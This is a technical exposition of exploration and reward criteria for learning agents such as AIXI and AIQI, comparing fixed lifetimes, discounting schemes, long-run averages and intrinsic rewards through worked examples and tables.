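Suppose a known option gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle. An untried option gives either 1 in every cycle, with probability p, or 0 in every cycle, and one trial reveals which. The agent stays with the new option if the trial succeeds and returns to the old one if it fails. Compared with never trying the new option, the agent therefore loses 0.5 once if the trial fails, but gains 0.5 in that cycle and every later one if it succeeds.

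With m cycles left, the expected gain is 0.5pm and the expected loss is 0.5(1 − p), so the trial is worthwhile if p exceeds 1/(m + 1). The agent needs a better than even chance in its last cycle, but a 1% chance is enough with 100 cycles left.

With discounting, the quasi-horizon Γₖ/γₖ replaces m. It equals 1/(1 − γ) for geometric weights and k + 1 for the quadratic weights 1/(k(k + 1)).

| Criterion | A trial now beats never trying if p exceeds | Example |
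|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m cycles left | 1/(m + 1) | 0.0099 for m = 100 |
| Moving horizon of h cycles | 1/(h + 1) | 0.0099 for h = 100 |
| Geometric discount | (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) | 0.091 at γ = 0.9, 0.0099 at γ = 0.99 |
| Quadratic discount, cycle k | 1/(k + 2) | 0.33 in cycle 1, 0.0098 in cycle 100 |
| Long-run average | 0 | any positive p is enough |
| Plain total | no threshold | every policy has an infinite expected total |

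If the history ends after each cycle with probability 1 − γ, the threshold is the same as under the geometric discount. In a reward-summable environment, the threshold depends on how the environment limits its total reward. If the environment multiplies the reward in cycle k by 2^(−k), p must exceed 1/3. If it gives full rewards until their total reaches 1, the agent can collect that total in two cycles with the known option, so it gains nothing from a trial.

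The table compares a trial now with no trial at all, but the agent can also wait. With a fixed lifetime, each cycle of delay lowers the expected total by p/2, so an agent that should try at all should try at once. The same holds under a geometric discount. Under the quadratic discount, waiting can be better, because the weight at stake in a failed trial falls faster with age than the weight that a success can still affect. A trial in cycle k beats a trial in cycle k + 1 only if p exceeds 2/(k + 4). At p = 0.01, a trial beats never trying from cycle 99, but waiting until cycle 196 is best.

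Under the long-run average, a trial raises the expected average from 0.5 to 0.5 + p/2 no matter when it happens, so the agent can put it off forever. Overtaking is more useful here because each cycle of delay permanently lowers the expected running total by p/2, so for any positive p the best policy is to try immediately.

### Agents that never find out

At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, a trial is worth 0.4775 and the known option 0.5, so the agent doesn't try. It learns nothing about the other option by taking the known one, so its estimate of p stays at 0.05 and it makes the same choice in every later cycle. If the untried option is the good one, the agent gets half the available reward forever. Raising γ lowers the threshold p must exceed for the agent to try, but some smaller p always remains below it. With quadratic weights, the threshold falls as the agent ages, and an agent with p = 0.05 makes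 its trial in cycle 36.

A general theorem gives a condition under which a learner escapes this trap. Legg calls an agent self-optimising in an environment if, with probability 1, its value approaches that of the best agent for that environment as time passes. Value is again the discounted reward still to come, divided by the remaining weight. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that if some agent is self-optimising in every environment of a class, then so is the agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of that class. AIXI maximises expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments.

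The proof uses the fact that the mixture agent has the highest weighted average value over the class, so its weighted average shortfall from the best possible values cannot exceed any other policy's. Because no shortfall is negative, the mixture agent's shortfall in the true environment, multiplied by that environment's weight, is at most any other policy's weighted average shortfall. If another policy comes within 0.001 of the best value in every environment, and the true environment has weight 0.1, the mixture agent comes within 0.01 of the best value in the true environment. The mixture agent's shortfall there goes to zero as the other policy's shortfalls do. The weights change with experience, but Hutter shows that, with probability one, the true environment's weight does not approach zero.

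The theorem does not help the agent at γ = 0.9. Hutter's discounted version requires convergence after any history, including one in which the agent never tried the new option. After such a history, the agent loses 0.05 by trying the option if it is bad, and 0.5 by not trying it if it is good. These losses are the same at every age, so no policy can make both vanish, and the class has no self-optimising agent. With quadratic weights, the loss from a failed trial in cycle k is only 1/(2(k + 1)), which shrinks to zero as k grows. The rule "try it now if you haven't yet" is then self-optimising, and by the theorem the mixture agent is too.

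Hutter extends this to all ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. The condition is that the ratio γₖ₊₁/γₖ tends to 1, as it does for 1/k² but not for geometric weights. An agent can then act at random for a while, estimate how the process works, and follow the best policy for its estimate. As the horizon grows, the random phase can get longer, which improves the estimate, while the phase's share of the remaining weight still tends to zero.

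For the undiscounted average, Hutter's theorem assumes a known lifetime m and allows a different policy for each m. If the agent spends about m^(2/3) cycles on random actions, exploration and estimation error each lower the average reward per cycle by about m^(−1/3), up to constants that depend on the process. For a lifetime of a million cycles, this is 10,000 cycles of exploration and a loss on the order of 1% of the possible reward.

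Convergence can still be very slow. In Legg's example, one of N buttons gives a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it, and the others give nothing. With a million equally plausible buttons, even the best agent makes about 500,000 wrong presses on average before finding the right one, although 20 bits are enough to specify it. If someone switches the machine off after 1,000 cycles, the agent will probably have received no reward, whatever the criterion.

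### Two doors

The trial above lost the agent little reward because it could go back. Legg retells an example of Hutter's in which the agent cannot go back. In the first cycle, it must open one of two unmarked doors. One leads to "heaven", where rewards are plentiful, and the other to "hell", where there are none, and the agent stays where it ends up. An agent that knows the environment always picks the door to heaven. Any agent that doesn't know the environment goes to hell with probability at least 1/2 under at least one arrangement of the doors.

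Patience does not lower the odds of success an agent needs to justify an irreversible choice. Suppose the agent can either keep a safe reward of 0.5 per cycle or open a door that leads to heaven, worth 1 per cycle, with probability p, and otherwise to a permanent reward of 0. Under a fixed lifetime, any discount or the average, opening the door is worth p times as much as certain heaven and the safe option is worth half as much, so opening the door is better only if p exceeds 1/2. A longer horizon makes recoverable experiments attractive at ever lower odds, but it increases the gains and losses of an irreversible choice in the same proportion.

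The criterion matters again if the agent can learn something before it chooses. Suppose that two doors are equally likely to be right, and a sign identifies the right one but takes n cycles to read, during which the agent earns nothing. Reading the sign is better than guessing for n below m/2 with a lifetime of m, for n up to 13 with γ = 0.95, and for any n under the average criterion. A quadratic agent in its first cycle would rather guess than spend two cycles reading, because half of its weight lies on cycle 1.

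Whether an agent in hell counts as a failure depends on the definition. Legg compares it with an optimal agent that chose its own door, so it falls short forever. Hutter's discounted definition compares the two from the same history. The best achievable value in hell is 0, and the agent achieves it, so it does not count as a failure. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge the same weakness in their own definitions of asymptotic optimality, under which an agent that deliberately walks into hell is optimal from then on. They say this seems unavoidable for learners in environments with traps.

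The weakness disappears if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike connects asymptotic optimality with regret, the difference between the best policy's total reward and the agent's. He shows that in such environments the regret of the Thompson sampling agent described earlier grows more slowly than time. The agent's average reward therefore approaches the best possible, even though it plans with a discount.

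### Learning in every computable environment

Weak asymptotic optimality averages, over all cycles so far, an agent's shortfall from the best achievable discounted value, so the agent may keep making experiments that lose reward as long as they become rare. Lattimore and Hutter's strong version requires the shortfall itself to tend to 0 in every computable deterministic environment.

"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" proves that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount. Suppose that one action always gives 1/2 and the other always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking the worthless action for stretches that cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight. Now suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but one such stretch makes the worthless action give 1 ever after. The policy never completes the stretch,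 so it acts as it did in the first environment. Its value stays at 1/2 or less, while the best achievable value is at least 3/4.

The weak version is possible under geometric weights. Lattimore and Hutter's policy lists all computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. In cycle n it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, and the burst lasts about log n cycles. Such bursts start infinitely often, but the share of time they take up tends to zero. Their length grows without limit, so they eventually exceed any fixed horizon. The agent therefore has infinitely many opportunities to take the best actions for a whole horizon by chance, which would expose a wrong model. With natural logarithms, however, the bursts reach 14 cycles, the effective horizon at γ = 0.95, only after about 1.2 million cycles.

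AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter cite Laurent Orseau's 2010 proof that it eventually stops exploring in some environments, which refuted an earlier conjecture of Hutter's. They expect that adding bursts of exploration would fix this. No computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal either, under any discount, because an environment can compute the policy's next action and reward only the other one.

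For quadratic weights, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal across all computable environments, even though a growing horizon was what the learner needed in ergodic processes. The results differ because of how long a test can take. In an ergodic process with finitely many states, the agent can learn what it needs from tests of a fixed typical length, which use a shrinking share of its remaining weight as the horizon grows. The class of all computable environments also includes some that require tests as long as the agent has already lived, and each of these tests uses up half of its remaining weight.

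Lattimore and Hutter expect their positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age, and their negative one to computable discounts whose horizon repeatedly reaches some fixed fraction of age. They leave the cases in between open. They also report that if the discount is replaced with a bound of 1 on total reward, as in the Legg–Hutter measure, all the negative results still hold but the positive one does not. A likely reason is that the class of environments satisfying this bound contains environments with every computable time preference, including those that defeat the quadratic agent.

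### Exploring at random forever

The proof that strong optimality is impossible relies on knowing when the policy will stop experimenting. This can't be known for a policy that always has some chance of taking a random action. Kim and Lee use this fact for their universal agent, AIQI, and point out that the impossibility result concerns deterministic policies.

AIQI is model-free, so it does not learn how its environment behaves. It uses a Bayesian mixture to predict the discounted reward over the next H cycles after each possible action. It takes the action with the highest prediction with probability 1 − τ, and otherwise acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that for every ε above 0 there are settings under which AIQI, with probability 1, eventually stays within ε of the best achievable value.

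The theorem's sufficient conditions are that the exploration rate τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10 and that the horizon H is long enough to leave at most that same fraction of the total discount weight beyond it. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, that allows one random choice in 2,000 cycles and requires a horizon of 149 cycles. As γ approaches 1, the permitted exploration rate goes to zero and the required horizon goes to infinity, so the theorem does not carry over to the undiscounted average.

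The theorem excludes quadratic weights because the agent uses a single H for its whole life, so its effective horizon must stay bounded. Hutter's condition for ergodic processes was the opposite, requiring the horizon to grow so that the reward lost to exploration would vanish. AIQI never stops losing reward to exploration and achieves only near-optimality.

The guarantee also requires the mixture to contain the correct predictions of the agent's own future rewards. Those rewards depend on the agent's policy, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The theorem gives no bound on how long "eventually" is, and it may be very long. With the settings above and two possible actions, a particular sequence of ten actions that the agent doesn't currently favour has a probability of about 10⁻³⁶.

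Because AIQI learns the value of its own behaviour, a history produced by another policy can mislead it. In Kim and Lee's example, the reward for an episode is 1 if the agent takes action 1 throughout, 0 if it starts with action 1 and then deviates, and a small amount, say 0.3, if it starts with any other action. Suppose the earlier policy chose the first action of each episode uniformly at random and, after starting with action 1, kept taking it for the rest of the episode only 15% of the time. AIQI then estimates that starting with action 1 is worth half as much as starting with another action, and avoids it. An agent that knew how the environment works would take action 1 throughout. AIQI is therefore not self-optimising, even where a self-optimising agent exists.

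### Rewards for learning itself

A designer can reward the agent for exploring instead of relying on later rewards to make exploration worthwhile. These intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's own experience, such as how rare an observation is or how much it changes the agent's beliefs. The designer still has to choose how to add them up, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that this choice can remove the agent's incentive to explore.

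Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine and keeping its display, which shows random digits and colours. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off the display. Either way, the agent will hear the alarm if it rings. The agent initially gives probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first possible moment, 1/8 to it ringing at the second, and so on.

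Suppose the reward is the information gained, measured in bits. Inspecting earns 1 bit at once, and the other choice earns nothing at first. After one chance for the alarm to ring, the inspecting agent's expected lead is about 0.69 bits, and after ten it is about 0.006 bits. The lead shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so inspection scores higher at every finite horizon and under every geometric discount. Over the endless history, however, every policy has an expected total of exactly 2 bits. If the reward is instead the squared change in the agent's probabilities, every policy has a total of 2/3.

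The two agents tie even though the total is finite, because information adds the same amount to it whenever it arrives, and an agent that only listens eventually becomes almost certain. But after any finite silence, the agent that skipped inspection cannot tell an alarm that will ring later from one that never will. In the worst case, its answer to the question that inspection would have answered is no more accurate than a coin toss.

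Viteri and colleagues consider a reward for rare observations, a bonus of 1/√(n + 1) for an observation that the agent has seen n times before. With this reward, all policies tie on both the total and the average. After 10,000 observations, an agent that inspects has collected about 200, and one that plays with both colours and digits on the display has collected about 360, but both totals grow without bound and both averages tend to zero. With a finite horizon of 64 or more observations, the policies no longer all tie, but every optimal policy skips the inspection, because random digits earn a bonus without teaching the agent anything.

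Rewarding an agent for the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities can even favour learning less. In another of their examples, the agent can learn four hidden bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. The summed reward is 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second. The information reward is 4 bits for the first and 3 bits for the second, which is the correct order.

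Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible environments, each with a positive initial probability, the undiscounted information total always ranks a policy higher when it gathers strictly better evidence. The theorem doesn't cover the alarm, because it could ring after any of infinitely many delays. No score can make complete exploration possible in an environment that prevents it. If the first action reveals one of two hidden bits and destroys the other, every policy leaves one bit unlearned, and the score can only determine which one.

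## Four policies scored under every criterion

Suppose an agent chooses once, before its first cycle, among four policies that lead to fixed streams of rewards:

- Steady pays 0.5 in every cycle.
- Investment pays nothing for 100 cycles, then 0.6 in every cycle.
- Sprint pays 1 for 60 cycles, then 0.4 in every cycle.
- Swings pays 1 and 0 in runs of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. It is Hutter's example of an average that never settles.

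The discounted values in the table are divided by the total weight, so a constant reward of 0.5 always scores 0.5.

| Criterion | Steady | Investment | Sprint | Swings | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite | four-way tie |
| Lifetime of 100 cycles | 50 | 0 | 76 | 58 | Sprint |
| Lifetime of 511 cycles | 255.5 | 246.6 | 240.4 | 341 | Swings |
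| Lifetime of 1,000 cycles | 500 | 540 | 436 | 341 | Investment |
| Lifetime of 2,047 cycles | 1,023.5 | 1,168.2 | 854.8 | 1,365 | Swings |
| Lower average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.333 | Investment |
| Upper average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.667 | Swings |
| Geometric discount, γ = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0.999 | 0.520 | Sprint |
| Geometric discount, γ = 0.9975 | 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.484 | 0.498 | Steady |
| Geometric discount, γ = 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.543 | 0.435 | 0.501 | Investment |
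| Quadratic discount, 1/(k(k + 1)) | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.990 | 0.667 | Sprint |

Two criteria don't need their own rows. Because the agent chooses only once, a moving horizon of m cycles gives the same scores as a lifetime of m cycles. If the history has a constant 1 − γ chance of ending after each cycle, the policies rank the same as under a geometric discount.

### Why each stream wins

The plain total can't separate the streams because all four keep paying forever.

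With a lifetime of 100 cycles, Sprint wins because its 60 good cycles make up most of the agent's life, while Investment has not yet produced any reward. Lifetimes of 511 and 2,047 cycles favour Swings because each ends just as a long run of 1s does. A lifetime of 1,000 cycles stops near the end of a run of 512 zeros, so Swings drops to last place and Investment wins.

The winning policy never stops changing as the lifetime grows. Swings wins for lifetimes from 1,556 to 2,374 cycles, Investment from 2,376 to 6,674, Swings again from 6,676 to 9,201, and so on. Steady does not win for any lifetime.

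The running average of Investment converges to 0.6, while that of Swings keeps moving between 1/3 and about 2/3. Investment therefore ranks above Swings under the lower average and below it under the upper average.

At γ = 0.9, the first 60 cycles carry 99.8% of the weight, so Sprint gets nearly the maximum. At γ = 0.999, they carry only 6%, and the first 100 cycles, in which Investment earns no reward, carry less than 10%, so Investment wins on its higher later reward. Steady wins in a narrow range between these values, where γ is too high for Sprint and too low for Investment. At γ = 0.9975, for example, the first 60 cycles carry 14% of the weight and the first 100 carry 22%.

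The quadratic discount puts half of its weight on the first cycle and all but 1/61 on the first 60, so Sprint wins easily. Swings comes second because its successive runs carry weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and the weights on its runs of 1s add up to 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. This score depends on which reward comes first. If every 1 in Swings were swapped for a 0 and every 0 for a 1, its quadratic score would be 1/3, but its lower and upper averages would stay the same.

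### Patience without a fixed end

Raising γ towards 1 eventually gives a fixed winner, but extending the lifetime does not. Investment ranks first for every γ above about 0.998, because the discounted value of Swings stays close to 1/2.

That value is 1 − γ + γ³ − γ⁷ + γ¹⁵ − …. Multiplying it by γ gives a series studied by Keating and Reade (2000) in *Summability of Alternating Gap Series*. They showed that its sum doesn't converge as γ approaches 1 but oscillates within about 0.00275 of 1/2. The oscillation is this small because geometric weights fade gradually across several runs, so the 1s and 0s nearly balance, whereas a lifetime cuts the stream off at one point, which may be the end of a run of 1s.

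*The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) uses this limit as a separate criterion. One stream is at least as good as another if the limit inferior of its discounted lead over the other is at least 0 as γ approaches 1. This rule ranks Investment first and can compare every pair except Steady and Swings, because the value of Swings keeps crossing 1/2. Overtaking, which compares running totals, can't rank Swings against any of the other three.

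Geometric weights don't always smooth out swings so well. *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) constructs sequences for every possible combination of equal and unequal limits. In one of its examples, which Jonsson and Voorneveld use, the reward is 0 from cycle k! to cycle 2k! − 1 for every whole number k, and 1 otherwise. The running average keeps falling to about 1/2 and the discounted value to about 3/4, and both keep returning to about 1. In general, the limits of the discounted value lie between the lower and upper averages, as Nakamura (2025) also proves in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*.

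### Putting the weights into the environment

The four streams are not reward-summable, but an environment can make them so by multiplying each reward by a weight before paying it, with weights that add up to at most 1. Four choices of weights give four different winners:

- With a weight of 2^(−k) in cycle k, Sprint wins with a total of almost exactly 1. Swings gets 0.617, Steady 0.5 and Investment less than 10⁻³⁰.
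- With 0.0025 × 0.9975^(k−1), Steady wins with 0.5.
- With 0.001 × 0.999^(k−1), Investment wins with 0.543.
- With 1/511 in each of the first 511 cycles and 0 afterwards, Swings wins with 0.667.

If the environment instead pays full rewards until their total reaches 1, all four streams tie again.

The agent's criterion is always the same, so the weights alone determine which policy wins. Lattimore and Hutter find it elegant to leave the weights to the environment, because this allows more complex preferences than a discount does. For instance, the weights could depend on whether the agent chooses Sprint or Investment. But they note that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

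*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* uses undiscounted rewards over fixed-length trials for practical tests, because a geometric discount would give the least weight to the late cycles, when an agent has probably learned the most. Among these four streams, Sprint would score highest in trials of 100 cycles and Investment in trials of 1,000.

### Three changes to the rewards

A reward stream may partly reflect how a designer set up the task rather than how well the agent does. The designer chooses where zero lies on the reward scale, which start-up period to count and when the clock starts. To test how much each criterion depends on these choices, we can make the same change to every stream: add a constant to every reward, replace the first thousand rewards with zeros, or put one extra zero at the front. The table shows whether each criterion keeps the same ranking after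 each change, for all streams and not just these four.

| Criterion | Add a constant | Replace the first thousand rewards | Delay by one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | No: infinite totals can change sign or stop existing | Only if the totals are infinite | Yes: the sum is the same |
| Fixed lifetime of m cycles | Yes: every total changes by m times the constant | No: they may be most or all of the lifetime | Not always: the last reward drops out |
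| Lower or upper average | Yes: every average changes by the constant | Yes: their share of the history shrinks to zero | Yes: one cycle has no effect in the long run |
| Geometric discount | Yes: every value changes by the same amount | No: early rewards carry weight | Yes: every value is multiplied by γ |
| Quadratic discount | Yes: every value changes by the same amount | No: early rewards carry the most weight | Not always: the weights shrink by different factors |
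| Bounded total | No: the totals become infinite | No: the lost payments may decide the ranking | Yes: the sum is the same |

#### Adding a constant

Subtracting 0.45 from every reward breaks the four-way tie under the plain total. Steady now earns 0.05 per cycle, and Investment loses 45 over its first 100 cycles and then earns 0.15 per cycle, so both totals are still infinite. Sprint eventually loses 0.05 per cycle, so its total is minus infinity. The running total of Swings oscillates ever more widely and has no limit.

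Discounted values don't have this problem. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves for geometric weights that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises the value of every state by c and leaves all preferences between actions unchanged. At γ = 0.9, adding 0.1 to every reward raises every discounted sum by 1. Alexander and Hutter note that this result assumes the agent can't end the history.

The lower and upper averages survive a constant but not every common addition. Suppose the agent also has a second income that pays 0 whenever Swings pays 1, and 1 whenever Swings pays 0. Swings and this income together give exactly 1 in every cycle. With Steady, the running average keeps moving between about 0.83 and 1.17. The income is the same whichever stream the agent chooses, yet it reverses both rankings:

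| | Steady | Swings | Steady with the income | Swings with the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower average | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Upper average | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.167 | 1 |

Nakamura calls the missing property additive independence, which requires that adding the same stream to two others not change their ranking. The long-run average has this property wherever it exists. Nakamura also studies rules that extend the average to all bounded streams while keeping the property. Such a rule must give Swings a single score, but additive independence allows any number from 1/3 to 2/3. Swings would rank ahead of Investment only if its score were above 0.6.

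#### Replacing the first thousand rewards

Computer scientists call a score prefix-independent if no finite beginning of the history affects it. *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (2024) lists the lower average as an example and the total as a counterexample. Investment therefore still scores highest on the lower average, and Swings on the upper average, even if someone changes the first thousand rewards differently in each stream.

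The winner changes under the discounts. At γ = 0.9, Sprint no longer benefits from its good start, and Investment now wins because it receives the most reward over the next few cycles. At γ = 0.999, Swings wins because, after cycle 1,000, it has only 23 more zeros before a run of 1,024 rewards of 1. It scores 0.671 as a share of the remaining weight, compared with 0.6 for Investment. Swings also wins under the quadratic discount, with 0.652.

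Economists usually require a ranking to satisfy the Pareto principle, which means preferring one stream to another if it is better in some cycles and worse in none. The averages violate this principle. Nakamura keeps only a weaker version, which applies when one stream is better in every cycle by at least some fixed amount.

#### Delaying everything by one cycle

Over a fixed lifetime, delaying a stream by one cycle removes the reward it would have produced in the last cycle. With a lifetime of 344 cycles, Swings beats Sprint by 174 to 173.6. A one-cycle delay takes 1 from Swings and only 0.4 from Sprint, so Sprint then wins by 173.2 to 173.

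Geometric weights never allow such a reversal. *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* (2016) classifies the discounted sum as prefix-linear but not prefix-independent. Adding the same rewards to the start of two streams does not change which is better, but adding different rewards can.

Under quadratic weights, delaying the four streams by one cycle doesn't change their order, but delaying them by 999 cycles does. After the longer delay, Investment scores 0.545 relative to the remaining weight, Steady and Swings about 0.5, and Sprint 0.434. A one-cycle delay does reverse the choice between a reward of 1 now and 0.9 in every later cycle. The single reward scores 0.5 against 0.45 without the delay, but 0.17 against 0.3 with it.

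Delaying the streams by one cycle gives each reward the weight of the following cycle. Only geometric weights, where each weight is the same multiple of the one before, always keep the ranking of streams the same.

Delaying one stream but not the others is a harder case. Jonsson and Voorneveld show that, in the limit as γ approaches 1, a one-cycle delay lowers a stream's value by exactly its long-run average. An extra first reward of 0.6 therefore offsets the delay for Investment, and 0.5 offsets it for Steady. Swings has no long-run average, so no exact offset exists, but Keating and Reade's result implies that a first reward above about 0.503 more than makes up for the delay and one below about 0.497 is too little.
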